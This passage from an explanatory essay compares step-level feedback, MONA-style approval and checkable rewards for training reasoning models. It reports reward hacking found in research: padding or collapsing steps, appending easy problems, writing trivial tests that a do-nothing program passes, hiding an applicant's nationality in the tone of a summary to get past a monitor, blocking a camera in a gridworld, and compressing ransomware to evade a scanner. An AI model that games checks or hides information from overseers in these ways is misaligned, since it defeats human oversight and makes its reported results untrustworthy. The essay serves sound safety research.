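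A reward model learns little from obvious mistakes, so the team mostly had people label solutions that reached a wrong answer but that the current process reward model rated highly. Labelling took place in ten rounds, and the team retrained the model between rounds. Labellers stopped at the first negative step, which kept the amount of work close to that of outcome feedback, since a person judging a whole solution without an answer key also has to look for its first mistake.

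The team tested the reward models with best-of-n on 500 held-out problems. With 1,860 candidates per problem, the process reward model picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time. The outcome reward model, which was trained on final answers, did only slightly better than a majority vote, and it fell further behind the process model as the number of candidates grew. On the easiest problems, the outcome model's accuracy dropped a little with more candidates, because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that it overrated. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, with 100 candidates each, the process model scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

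The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison, training smaller models on the same solutions. Human labels would have cost too much, so the large process reward model provided the labels instead. The models trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcome labels at every dataset size. Outcome labels from the large model also worked better than those from the answer key, which mark a solution correct if its final answer is right, even when the reasoning is bad.

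Lightman and colleagues think scale explains why Uesato and colleagues found so little difference. In their own data, a small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of outcome labels. They also argue that step feedback has a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performs better. However, they used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. The reward model also missed some errors. In a problem about two people swapping coloured balls, it accepted a solution that counted five favourable outcomes when there were ten.

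### From step scores to a search

To choose between solutions, a program has to combine the step scores for each solution into a single score. Lightman and colleagues multiply the probabilities that each step is correct, which gives the reward model's estimate of the probability that the whole solution is correct. The alternative is to use the lowest step score, on the principle that a solution is only as sound as its weakest step.

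These rules can rank solutions differently. Ten steps that each score 0.95 have a product of 0.60 and a minimum of 0.95. Three steps that score 0.98, 0.98 and 0.70 have a product of 0.67 and a minimum of 0.70. The product ranks the shorter solution higher despite its doubtful step, while the minimum ranks the longer one higher. In practice the choice mattered little, with the product reaching 78.2% and the minimum 77.6% when the researchers counted neutral steps as good.

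In a beam search, the program applies the same rule to unfinished solutions. Suppose it keeps two at a time. Solution A has step scores of 0.95 and 0.90 so far, and B has 0.99 and 0.80. The policy writes two possible third steps for each:

| Partial solution | Score of third step | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first continuation | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| A, second continuation | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
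| B, first continuation | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| B, second continuation | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

When the program ranks continuations by the product of their step scores, it keeps the first continuation of each solution and drops A's second continuation before finishing it. Ranking by the minimum gives B's two continuations the same score, because they share their weakest step.

Uesato and colleagues used a beam of one to produce training examples. At each step, the policy generated 96 candidates, and the program kept the one that the process reward model scored highest. On test questions, choosing step by step did slightly worse than choosing among whole solutions, raising the rate of wrong answers by one to two percentage points in early experiments.

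One reason may be that sound steps do not always help. In the first phase of PRM800K, labellers built solutions one step at a time, continuing from steps they had approved. Many of these solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that barely made progress towards an answer.

### Labels without labellers

PRM800K covers only 12,000 problems, and labelling more is expensive. Math-Shepherd, a 2024 method, avoids human step labels if the final answers are known. *MM-PRM* (2025), which applies process reward models to maths problems with images, describes how a model completes a partial solution many times, and the share of completions that reach the right answer becomes the label for the latest step. If six of eight completions succeed, the step gets 0.75. At eight completions per step, a ten-step solution needs 80, so the method replaces labellers' time with a lot of computing.

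Unlike a human label, the resulting number estimates how likely the model is to succeed from this point, which is what a value model predicts. A false step scores well if the model usually corrects it or if the mistake doesn't affect the answer, while a sound step scores badly if the rest of the problem is too hard for the model. The same step can also get a different label when a stronger model writes the completions.

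*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which human experts had marked the first wrong step. The score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones. A reward model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels scored 31.5 out of 100, and one trained on PRM800K scored 56.5. The labels may not explain the whole gap, because the two models weren't built to differ only in their labels.

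Automatic labels come closer to human ones if both are answers to the same question. Rahman and colleagues had a language model check every step 16 times, without an answer key, and used the majority verdict as the label. A reward model trained on these labels scored 67.5. The researchers also marked 788 steps by hand, and the majority verdicts matched their marks on 89% of the steps, compared with 76% for a single check. The labels got slightly worse when the checking model could see the right answer, because it tended to approve flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and reject sound steps in solutions that didn't.

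### What DeepSeek abandoned

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried step feedback and tree search while developing its reasoning model R1, and dropped both in favour of rewarding results that a program could check. Its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists three problems with process reward models. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, the model in training learns to exploit the reward model, so developers have to retrain the reward model, which takes more resources.

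To use Monte Carlo tree search, DeepSeek had its model mark its reasoning steps and used a value model to guide the search. It then trained both models on the results, as in AlphaZero. The number of possible texts grows far faster than the number of positions in a chess search, so DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each node. The search then tended to settle on mediocre solutions. The value model, which guides every step, also proved hard to train well enough for the system to keep improving.

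DeepSeek offers these explanations without giving measurements for either failed attempt, and it says the methods might still work for others. It accepts that a process reward model is good at ranking finished answers or guiding a search, which is how Lightman and colleagues used theirs, but says that in large-scale training the benefit did not justify the extra computing.

### Padding, collapsing and appending

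Rahman and colleagues show how a policy can exploit step rewards. They trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model against reward models that check each step of a solution and then judge the whole. The model learned three kinds of exploit, depending on how the researchers turned these judgements into a reward.

**Padding with extra steps.** One version of the reward was

0.4 × (steps judged correct / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict

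where the verdict is 1 for a solution judged correct and 0 otherwise. A failed solution with four good steps out of five earns 0.32. If the policy splits the good steps until 19 out of 20 are correct, it earns 0.38 without fixing the mistake. The trained model did much the same, breaking simple sums into several steps. Its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps to 39 between the 80th and 270th rounds of training.

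Another version scored each step +1 or −1 and divided that score by the number of steps. Each step in a correct ten-step solution then earns 0.1, while a single step containing the whole solution earns 1. The policy learned to put everything into one step. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports a similar collapse with a different formula, which penalised solutions with more steps, and another case in which the model wrote no real steps. Adding a reward for correct final answers helped, but a run that doubled the weight on the step rewards still broke down.

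The policy attempted the problem, then added an unrelated one that it could solve. The reward model judged the added problem and gave full marks. Rewards reached their maximum within 50 to 100 rounds, while accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero. The same exploit worked against a reward model that judged only the final answer, though it took about 400 rounds, so the problem is not specific to step feedback. The researchers stopped it by requiring exactly one answer with nothing after it.

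Padding and collapsing both follow from DeepSeek's first objection. If a step has no clear definition, the policy's output determines where each one ends, and any reward that depends on the number of steps can train it to move those boundaries. Lightman and colleagues avoided this by training their model to write one step per line and then not training it further.

Better labels would not have prevented this padding, because a padded solution may contain nothing false. Human labels have not stopped reward hacking either. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained one reward model on PRM800K with its human labels and another on the same solutions without them, using a language model's own estimates of where the first mistake lay. In reinforcement learning, policies quickly exploited the reward model trained on human labels, but exploited the other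 less often and less severely.

Step-by-step checking can still help in training once developers close these loopholes. With the format rules in place, Rahman and colleagues averaged 47.4% accuracy on six maths benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on an answer key. The reward model explained its judgement of each step before giving a final verdict, but only the final verdict counted towards the reward. Without the explanations, accuracy was 44.1%, about the same as with the answer key. In a comparison on three benchmarks, using the step verdicts directly raised accuracy to 44.0%, from 41.1% with the final verdict alone, but padding returned unless the researchers penalised extra steps.

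### Step credit from final results

Two papers from 2025 made tree search useful in training after all, by calculating each step's credit from checked final answers. *TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with six complete answers to each problem. In each answer, it finds the two points where the model was least certain of its next word and writes two new endings from each point. This produces 30 answers with roughly the computation needed for 16 independent ones, because many share a beginning. A step's value is the fraction of answers containing it that are correct.

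Suppose four of a problem's eight answers are correct, so that the whole tree has a value of 0.5. Four answers pass through step A, and three of them are correct, which gives A a value of 0.75. Two of those four continue through step B, and one is correct, so B has a value of 0.5. TreeRL rewards a step for doing better than the tree as a whole and better than the step before it:

reward = (value − value of the tree) + (value − value of the previous step)

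A earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. B earns 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, because it started from a good position and made it worse. The program then divides each reward by the square root of the number of answers that share the step, since a shared step would otherwise count many times.

This design addresses both of DeepSeek's objections to tree search. Branching only at uncertain points keeps the tree small, and counting correct answers removes the need for a value model. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 44.5% accuracy on six maths and coding benchmarks, compared with 41.6% when trained on independent answers. The gains on two other models were 2.1 and 1.3 percentage points. Both methods generated roughly the same amount of text, but TreeRL trained on nearly twice as many answers in each round, which may account for some of the improvement. Hou and colleagues also report that ordinary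 Monte Carlo tree search found fewer correct answers than independent sampling with the same amount of computation.

*DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) keeps more of Monte Carlo tree search. The program compares all the unfinished branches in the tree and extends the most promising one, instead of starting from the root each time. When it finds a correct answer, it credits each step on the path, giving more to later steps. In a five-step solution, the last step gets 1 and the first gets 0.2. If every new answer is wrong, the program lowers the scores along the path on which the model was most confident, but a step that has already led to a correct answer keeps its positive score.

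To save computation, the program searches only on problems the model usually fails and stores the solutions it finds. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached an average of 62.95% on maths benchmarks, the best result for its size at the time. Training took less than a fifth of the computing time needed for longer training without search.

Both papers support the claim that credit for individual steps helps a model learn, but they drop the claim that people should judge those steps. A step earns credit when the answers that follow it are correct, so the feedback still depends on outcomes, applied across a tree of steps. If the model in the face-mask problem kept reaching the correct answer of 12, its false step about two days in a day would earn credit too. Counting correct answers also requires an answer key, so the method can't be used for the long-term forecasts and policy questions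 that Ought had in mind.

Replacing the learned judge with a program is another way to avoid exploits. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that process reward models are as easy to game as reward models for whole answers. It proposes automatically checking that each operation takes and returns the right kind of data. These checks need no labels, but a step can pass them and still be wrong.

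Human step labels are hardest to replace where no answer key exists, or where the reasoning itself matters, as in teaching. Uesato and colleagues recommend step feedback when there is no reliable and complete measure of the outcome. Their experiments and those of Lightman and colleagues are weaker evidence for such cases than they appear, because Uesato's annotators had a reference solution and Lightman's labellers had the correct final answer. Neither experiment tested whether people can judge steps without being given the answer.

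## The case for approving plans before they are carried out

Judging each step does not stop a system from planning towards a reward it should not get. Training with step feedback usually still adds up the rewards over the whole task, so an early step gets credit for later rewards even if its only use is to make a later check easier to pass.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking. They define it as an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward and requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. In their example, developers train an agent to make money with a computer, and it discovers that it can send ransomware by email. The developers penalise it whenever a scanner finds malicious code in its outgoing messages. Ordinary training can then teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Compressing a file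 looks harmless, and it brings in money only through the emails that follow.

Supporters of approving plans in advance want people to reward each action for how good they expect it to be, with no credit passed back from later results. Training would then favour compressing the file only if the person judging it thought it was a good idea at the time.

### Approval-directed agents

The idea goes back to *Approval directed agents*, a 2014 essay by Paul Christiano, who was later lead author of the 2017 paper that gave RLHF its modern form. Christiano imagines a person, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Before each action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each option if he considered it at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. Hugh does not have to be present, because Arthur uses predicted ratings.

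An action has to look good to both Arthur and Hugh, so Arthur's decisions can be no better than the weaker judge allows. In chess, Arthur would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. Christiano suggests raising this limit by giving the imagined Hugh hours to think, powerful computers and a team of assistants. He also suggests having Hugh rate much smaller decisions, such as which lines of play Arthur should explore, instead of the final move. Human judgement would then guide the search itself, and Christiano thinks the resulting player could be much smarter than Hugh.

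He also expects such agents to fail more gently than agents that pursue a goal. If Hugh is apathetic and rates carelessly, Arthur does careless work and Hugh soon notices, whereas an agent with a badly specified goal has a reason to hide the problem. Hugh still has to choose the rating scale carefully. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing under him, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best option and 0 to the rest, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh would rate a fatal crossing at −1,000, the expected rating falls to about −9, so Arthur doesn't cross.

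Christiano saw that an agent maximising Hugh's ratings might find actions that Hugh overrates because he doesn't understand them. In response, he proposed making the agent's internal decisions approval-directed too, including which calculations it runs. He thought the most important open question was probably whether anyone could realistically build such an agent.

### The term that MONA removes

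Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, turned the idea into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). When ordinary reinforcement learning trains the choice of action a in situation s at step i, it maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

where r is the reward for a single step, E is an average over what may happen next, and γ is a number up to 1 that can make distant rewards count for less. MONA maximises

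r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + approval(sᵢ, aᵢ)

An overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task replaces all the future rewards in the bracket. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what actually happens. The optimisation extends only one step ahead, so any longer foresight has to come from the overseer.

MONA therefore has no counterpart to the backup phase of Monte Carlo tree search. Approval serves as a value model, but developers must not base it on the rewards that followed an action.

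Farquhar and colleagues prove that under MONA an agent can gain only by influencing the current situation, the current reward and the approval, whereas under ordinary training it can gain by influencing every later situation and reward. Because a MONA agent can gain by influencing the approval, it still has an incentive to mislead the overseer.

David Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, told Filan in the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* that ordinary RLHF for chatbots is already close to MONA. This training optimises one response at a time, so the difference matters mainly for agents that take many actions in a row. Lindner suggests letting an agent work for an hour and asking whether its approach is good, instead of letting it work for a day and judging the result.

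### Writing the tests, then the code

In the paper's main example, a language model receives a programming problem in plain English. It writes ten tests that a correct program should pass, then writes the program. A second language model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but is not told to check how much of the problem they cover. The program's score is the share of the first model's tests that it passes, minus a small penalty for length. The setup imitates people relying on an AI system to help define how they will measure its work.

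The test score counts a tenth as much as the program's score. Suppose thorough tests score 0.9 and easy ones 0.8, and that the agent's program would pass 70% of the thorough tests and all of the easy ones. Leaving out the length penalty and discounting, thorough tests earn a total of 0.09 + 0.70 = 0.79 under ordinary training and easy tests earn 0.08 + 1.00 = 1.08, so ordinary training reinforces writing easy tests. Under MONA, the first step earns only 0.09 for thorough tests and 0.08 for easy ones, so MONA reinforces writing thorough tests. It then trains the programming step on that step's own reward.

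The researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on 649 problems and kept another 500 for evaluation. After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the agent was asked for a program to sort a list. It wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The agent trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned more reward, but its programs did worse on high-quality tests that the agent had not written. Both methods used the same rewards, so the difference came from ordinary training passing credit back to earlier steps.

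There are two complications. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement, which they believe subtly affected what it learned. The scoring of the tests also matters. Lindner told Filan that the scoring model probably gave thorough tests higher scores even though it wasn't instructed to, and that the team never tried scoring correctness alone. If easy and thorough tests had scored the same, MONA would not have pushed the agent toward either, and the agent's initial habits would have determined which kind it wrote.

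MONA therefore works best if preparing a hack looks at least slightly worse to the overseer than doing the job properly. Lindner expects that it usually will, because such preparations tend to look odd even to someone who can't tell what they are for.

### A hidden nationality and a blocked camera

The second experiment used invented loan applications. The agent summarised each application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that an applicant's nationality predicted the right decision every time, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. They wanted decisions that ignored nationality, so a monitor penalised any hint of it in the summary. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

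MONA reached roughly that level. Ordinary training went well beyond it, close to a perfect score, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise in either case. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not. The ordinary agent had learned to signal the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summaries. It said a Welsh teacher had a very low debt-to-income ratio, but warned that an English teacher with identical finances had very little disposable income.

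In a later revision of the paper, Farquhar and colleagues report that they had accidentally reversed the monitor's reward in one run, so that the agent gained by mentioning nationality. It still hid the information in its tone, which means the penalty can't have taught it to hide. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began. They also tested whether the trick really took two steps. Early in training, the slanted summaries worked about as well on an untrained copy of the model, so little coordination was needed. Later, the agent became better than the copy at reading its own summaries.

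The third experiment used a 4 × 4 grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent is meant to push in only one box, and a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. But each box earns a reward of 1, so the agent can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. To set the approval, the researchers calculated how well an ideal agent could expect to do from each position. Using the team's released data, Heath (2026) confirmed in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that ordinary training led the agent to cheat 91.5% of the time and do the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, it cheated 0% of the time and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

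The simple grid let the researchers run experiments that would have been hard with language models. When they started MONA with an agent that always blocked the camera, training removed the habit, so the method can correct this behaviour as well as prevent it. They also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised, up to the full 50, and found that it blocked the camera when the horizon was long enough. When they added random errors to the approval, an agent that looked only one step ahead often couldn't do the task, but one with a somewhat longer horizon still behaved well. Lindner put the workable range at roughly five to fifteen steps. He also called random errors a fairly benign case, since a real overseer's mistakes may be systematic.

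The researchers designed all three environments so that cheating would appear and be easy to measure. The revision reports a fourth environment, which gave no clear result. In it, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this but settled on competitive bidding, as they did under MONA.

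### Good plans that nobody would approve

An overseer who cannot see why a plan is good will not reward it. Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 first looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would find it difficult or impossible to learn such a move. Ordinary training can teach it because winning at Go is perfectly defined. When the reward is imperfect, a baffling strategy may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the reward, and the overseer may not be able to tell which.

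Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks the example exaggerates how much is lost by requiring approval. Lee and the commentators found the move strange but took it seriously, so a top player might have approved it even if a good amateur would not. Other AI innovations, especially in openings, made sense to people only about ten moves later. Filan proposes training a Go program with approval from a strong amateur and measuring how far it surpasses that player. Lindner expects such methods to reach well beyond human level, because recognising a good idea is easier than having one. He often sees research proposals that he would never have thought of but can tell are excellent.

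The proofs show only that MONA does at least as well as an expert, and is optimal if the expert is, when the approval equals the future reward the expert would earn after each action and the agent optimises perfectly. They don't show how much an agent would gain from ordinary human approval.

Letting the agent optimise further ahead usually recovers some performance and brings back some of the risk, but not always. For example, suppose one path has rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another has −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead picks the first path and gets a total of 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, picks the second path and gets −91. A short-sighted agent can also take the first steps of a hack because they happen to look good. Farquhar and colleagues therefore guarantee only that training gives no credit for setting up multi-step hacks, not that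 MONA prevents them. In 2025, they advised developers to rely on better monitoring for the systems of the time and to keep MONA for much more capable ones, or for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

### Approval that depends on results

Calculating approval from what happens next would be cheaper than asking people, but it brings back reward hacking. In the loan experiment, the researchers gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let the copy make the decision, and used the resulting score as the approval. The agent soon learned to slant its summaries so that the copy would pick up the applicant's nationality. Looking only one step ahead did not help, because the reward for that step now included the result of the hack.

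The same objection applies to Math-Shepherd and TreeRL, which credit a step when the answers that follow it are correct. It also applies to showing overseers the consequences before they judge, whatever other advantages that may have.

Forecasts can also let a plan's results influence its approval. If the overseer consulted a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was going to succeed. Filan raises a similar objection from the researcher Richard Ngo, that a person who imagines a plan's result may be fooled by it, just as they could be fooled by the real one. Filan sees a danger when the overseer foresees that an action will pay off but not how. In Filan's view, MONA is safe when the overseer doesn't foresee the payoff, and also when they see how it will come about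 and object. Lindner agrees but thinks the dangerous case is uncommon when people do the forecasting themselves.

In practice, developers would probably train a model to predict approval, as they do in RLHF. Heath tried this in the camera game, using one classifier to predict intended behaviour, another to predict cheating, and the difference between their outputs as the approval. In the best run, the agent never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat. The result doesn't show whether learned approval would stay safe in an agent trained long enough to be competent.

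### A single persuasive action

MONA does not stop an agent from winning undeserved approval with a single action. A chatbot that agrees with a user's mistaken belief can earn a high rating with one response. In the programming task, the agent sometimes wrote a program that listed each test input with its expected output instead of solving the problem. The penalty for length removed the incentive to do this, and the researchers argue that single-step tricks are generally easier to spot and fix. Letting an agent explain its action can help the overseer understand it, but also gives the agent another way to persuade the overseer.

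In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue that single-step tricks are usually less dangerous too, because one action can change less than several can. Developers choose how much counts as a step, and Lindner recommends the largest step in which the system could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't undo. Shorter steps are easier to judge but require more approvals. Help from other AI systems might let people judge longer ones.

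This choice is especially important when a person approves a whole plan at once. The plan then counts as a single step, so its parts can work together to win approval in ways that MONA does not prevent. A search increases the risk if it generates hundreds of plans and shows the person only the one with the highest predicted approval, since that plan may have scored highest because it was the most persuasive.

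## The case for rewarding checkable results instead

An agent that needs approval for its plans can learn only strategies its overseer recognises as good. Some researchers think this limit affects every use of human judgement in training, and that a powerful search makes it worse. A search returns whatever scores highest, so if the scores come from people, directly or through a reward model, a strong enough search will find answers that please them without being right. Supporters of this view want developers to train reasoning on results a program can check, such as the answer to a maths problem, the output of a piece of code or the validity of a proof.

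### AlphaGo with human raters

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the case with a thought experiment in *RLHF is just barely RL* (2024). AlphaGo learned from games of Go, adjusting its play to win more often, and eventually beat the best human players. Karpathy imagines training it with RLHF instead. People would look at pairs of board positions and pick the one they preferred. After about 100,000 comparisons, developers would train a reward model to imitate these choices, and AlphaGo would learn to reach positions that the reward model scored highly.

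Karpathy thinks this would not have worked nearly as well. The reward model would have learned a "vibe check", or how good a position looks, rather than whether it leads to a win. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Karpathy makes the same complaint about reward models for language models and adds that developers can't run RLHF for very long, because the language model soon learns to game the reward.

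The thought experiment may underrate what a search can do with human opinions. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scored positions with rules that its designers had largely written by hand, and it won by looking much further ahead than a person can. But whenever its search reached a checkmate, the result no longer depended on anyone's opinion, whereas an AlphaGo trained purely on raters' impressions would have had only opinions to rely on.

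Even in Go, developers had to choose a scoring rule that a program could apply. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, explains in Dwarkesh's interview *Eric Jang* that human players usually stop long before the end and agree on which stones are lost. Go programs use the Tromp–Taylor rules, which settle the result by a simple count. The programs have to play to the end because an earlier count could give a player territory that an experienced human would see as lost.

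Few tasks have such a rule. Karpathy asked how anyone could objectively reward summarising an article or telling a joke, and thought in 2024 that nobody had convincingly made true reinforcement learning work for language models on open-ended tasks at scale. The situation soon changed for tasks with checkable answers. Willison (2025) quotes Karpathy's review of 2025, which describes training on verifiable rewards as the new major stage in building a language model. According to another passage that Willison quotes, this training used computing power that companies had meant for pretraining and accounted for most of the year's progress.

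### Judging before or after the result

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, turn Karpathy's complaint into a general argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert judges an action without seeing its consequences. An agent trained this way cannot discover strategies that the expert undervalues, so its performance usually hits an "impenetrable ceiling".

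Silver and Sutton illustrate the point with the history of physics. An agent trained on the best human answers of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's laws. People got past each of these ways of thinking by testing their ideas against the world. Silver and Sutton want agents to do the same using grounded rewards, which are signals that come from the environment. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate and sleep, an AI tutor from exam results, and a system that designs materials from measurements of their strength.

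People can supply grounded rewards too. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty is measuring a consequence of the recipe, whereas an expert who reads the recipe and predicts that the cake will be good is making a prejudgement. MONA makes almost the same distinction but recommends prejudgement, because training on results also rewards an agent for faking them.

The limit that human feedback places on performance is probably higher than Silver and Sutton imply, because the WebGPT results suggest that people can recognise better answers than they could write. This limit matters most for strategies that look wrong until they succeed, such as AlphaGo's move 37.

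Silver and Sutton's best evidence for grounded rewards comes from mathematics. DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written. It then generated another 100 million by working with a proof checker, more than any group of raters could have judged, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

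DeepSeek applied the idea to a general language model after trying process reward models and tree search and dropping both. *DeepSeek-R1* first describes an experimental model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek skipped the usual fine-tuning on example answers for this model because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored.

R1-Zero's reward came from two equally weighted rules. The accuracy rule compared the model's final answer to a maths problem with the answer key, or ran its program against tests. The format rule checked that the model had put its reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models, either for whole answers or for individual steps, because it had seen reward hacking in large-scale training.

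The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each answer with other answers to the same problem. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each problem, and the program gave each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and all of them follow the format. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage rises to 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards.

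Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A cap limits how much the model can gain from changing an answer's probability in a single update. A small penalty for KL divergence also discourages drift from a reference model, but DeepSeek replaced that reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed drift without tying the model to its starting point.

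GRPO needs no value model because it compares each answer's reward with the group's average. But every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including those in wrong turns on the way to a correct result. Dwarkesh contrasts this with AlphaGo, whose tree search provides a better move at every turn. Training a language model on final results requires working out which of perhaps 100,000 tokens made the answer right or wrong.

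Checkable rewards make up for this because they can be given for far more answers. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 problems per step and 16 answers per problem, or about 5.3 million answers in total, and no person had to judge any of them. Its accuracy on the AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with a majority vote among several answers. Its chains of thought also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although DeepSeek had rewarded only the result and the format.

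### Where preferences returned

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. It also did poorly at writing and general questions, which its training had not covered. To make R1, the version for the public, DeepSeek brought human preferences back in several places:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a readable, conversational style.
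2. It ran reinforcement learning with an added reward for the share of words in the right language. This slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer text they can read.
3. It sampled answers from the resulting model, selected good ones and fine-tuned on them, together with examples of writing and other general tasks.
4. It ran a second stage of reinforcement learning for 1,700 steps. Maths, coding and logic problems kept their rule-based rewards, and learned preference rewards for general requests came in only for the last 400 steps.

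DeepSeek kept the last phase short because it found that more training on preference rewards could lead to reward hacking. The reward model for helpfulness scored only the final summary that the user reads, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The reward model for safety scored the whole response, including the chain of thought, because harmful content could appear there too.

The preferences about helpfulness came from DeepSeek's earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, rather than directly from people. DeepSeek had the model compare each pair of answers four times, varying their order, and averaged the results. It then discarded pairs with close results and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers, which left 66,000 pairs. For safety, it used 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines.

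R1 therefore supports a narrower claim than Karpathy's thought experiment might suggest. Checkable rewards were enough to teach difficult reasoning, but DeepSeek still used learned preference models to make the model pleasant, useful and safe.

### Ten thousand agents and a proof checker

A proof checker is the strictest source of checkable rewards. It accepts a proof written in a formal language such as Lean only if every step follows from the rules. In September 2026, OpenAI combined such a checker with a very large search to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. The problem asks whether, under the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, the speed of a flow that starts smoothly can grow without limit in a finite time.

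OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of about 10,000 AI agents found a proof that a blowup can happen, 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem produced about 130 billion tokens, which would take one person roughly 700 years to read at 250 words a minute. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars.

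The agents first found an argument in ordinary mathematics, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean and verifying it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) notes that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result on the day of the announcement. AlphaProof, by contrast, used its proof checker throughout training.

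People made many of the decisions about where to search. OpenAI's researchers chose the problems after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of them. They told some groups of agents to prove that solutions always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents then settled a similar question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. The researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target, moved agents to it from other problems and gave them the new result. Later they used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to gather the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others, including the group that went on to find the proof.

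Earlier human work may also have contributed. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent almost a year on related problems, partly using OpenAI's products. Willison (2026) recounts Buckmaster's complaint about how OpenAI came to work on the same question in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work. It thinks anonymised data from their use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but cannot rule this out.

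Choosing what to prove also took human judgement. Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (2026) that the proof relies on a carefully constructed outside force acting on the fluid. The official problem statement allows such a force, but most experts wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up without one. Three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method could not be extended to that case. Howlett says the AI exploited a loophole, although OpenAI's researchers had given some of the agents the versions with a force.

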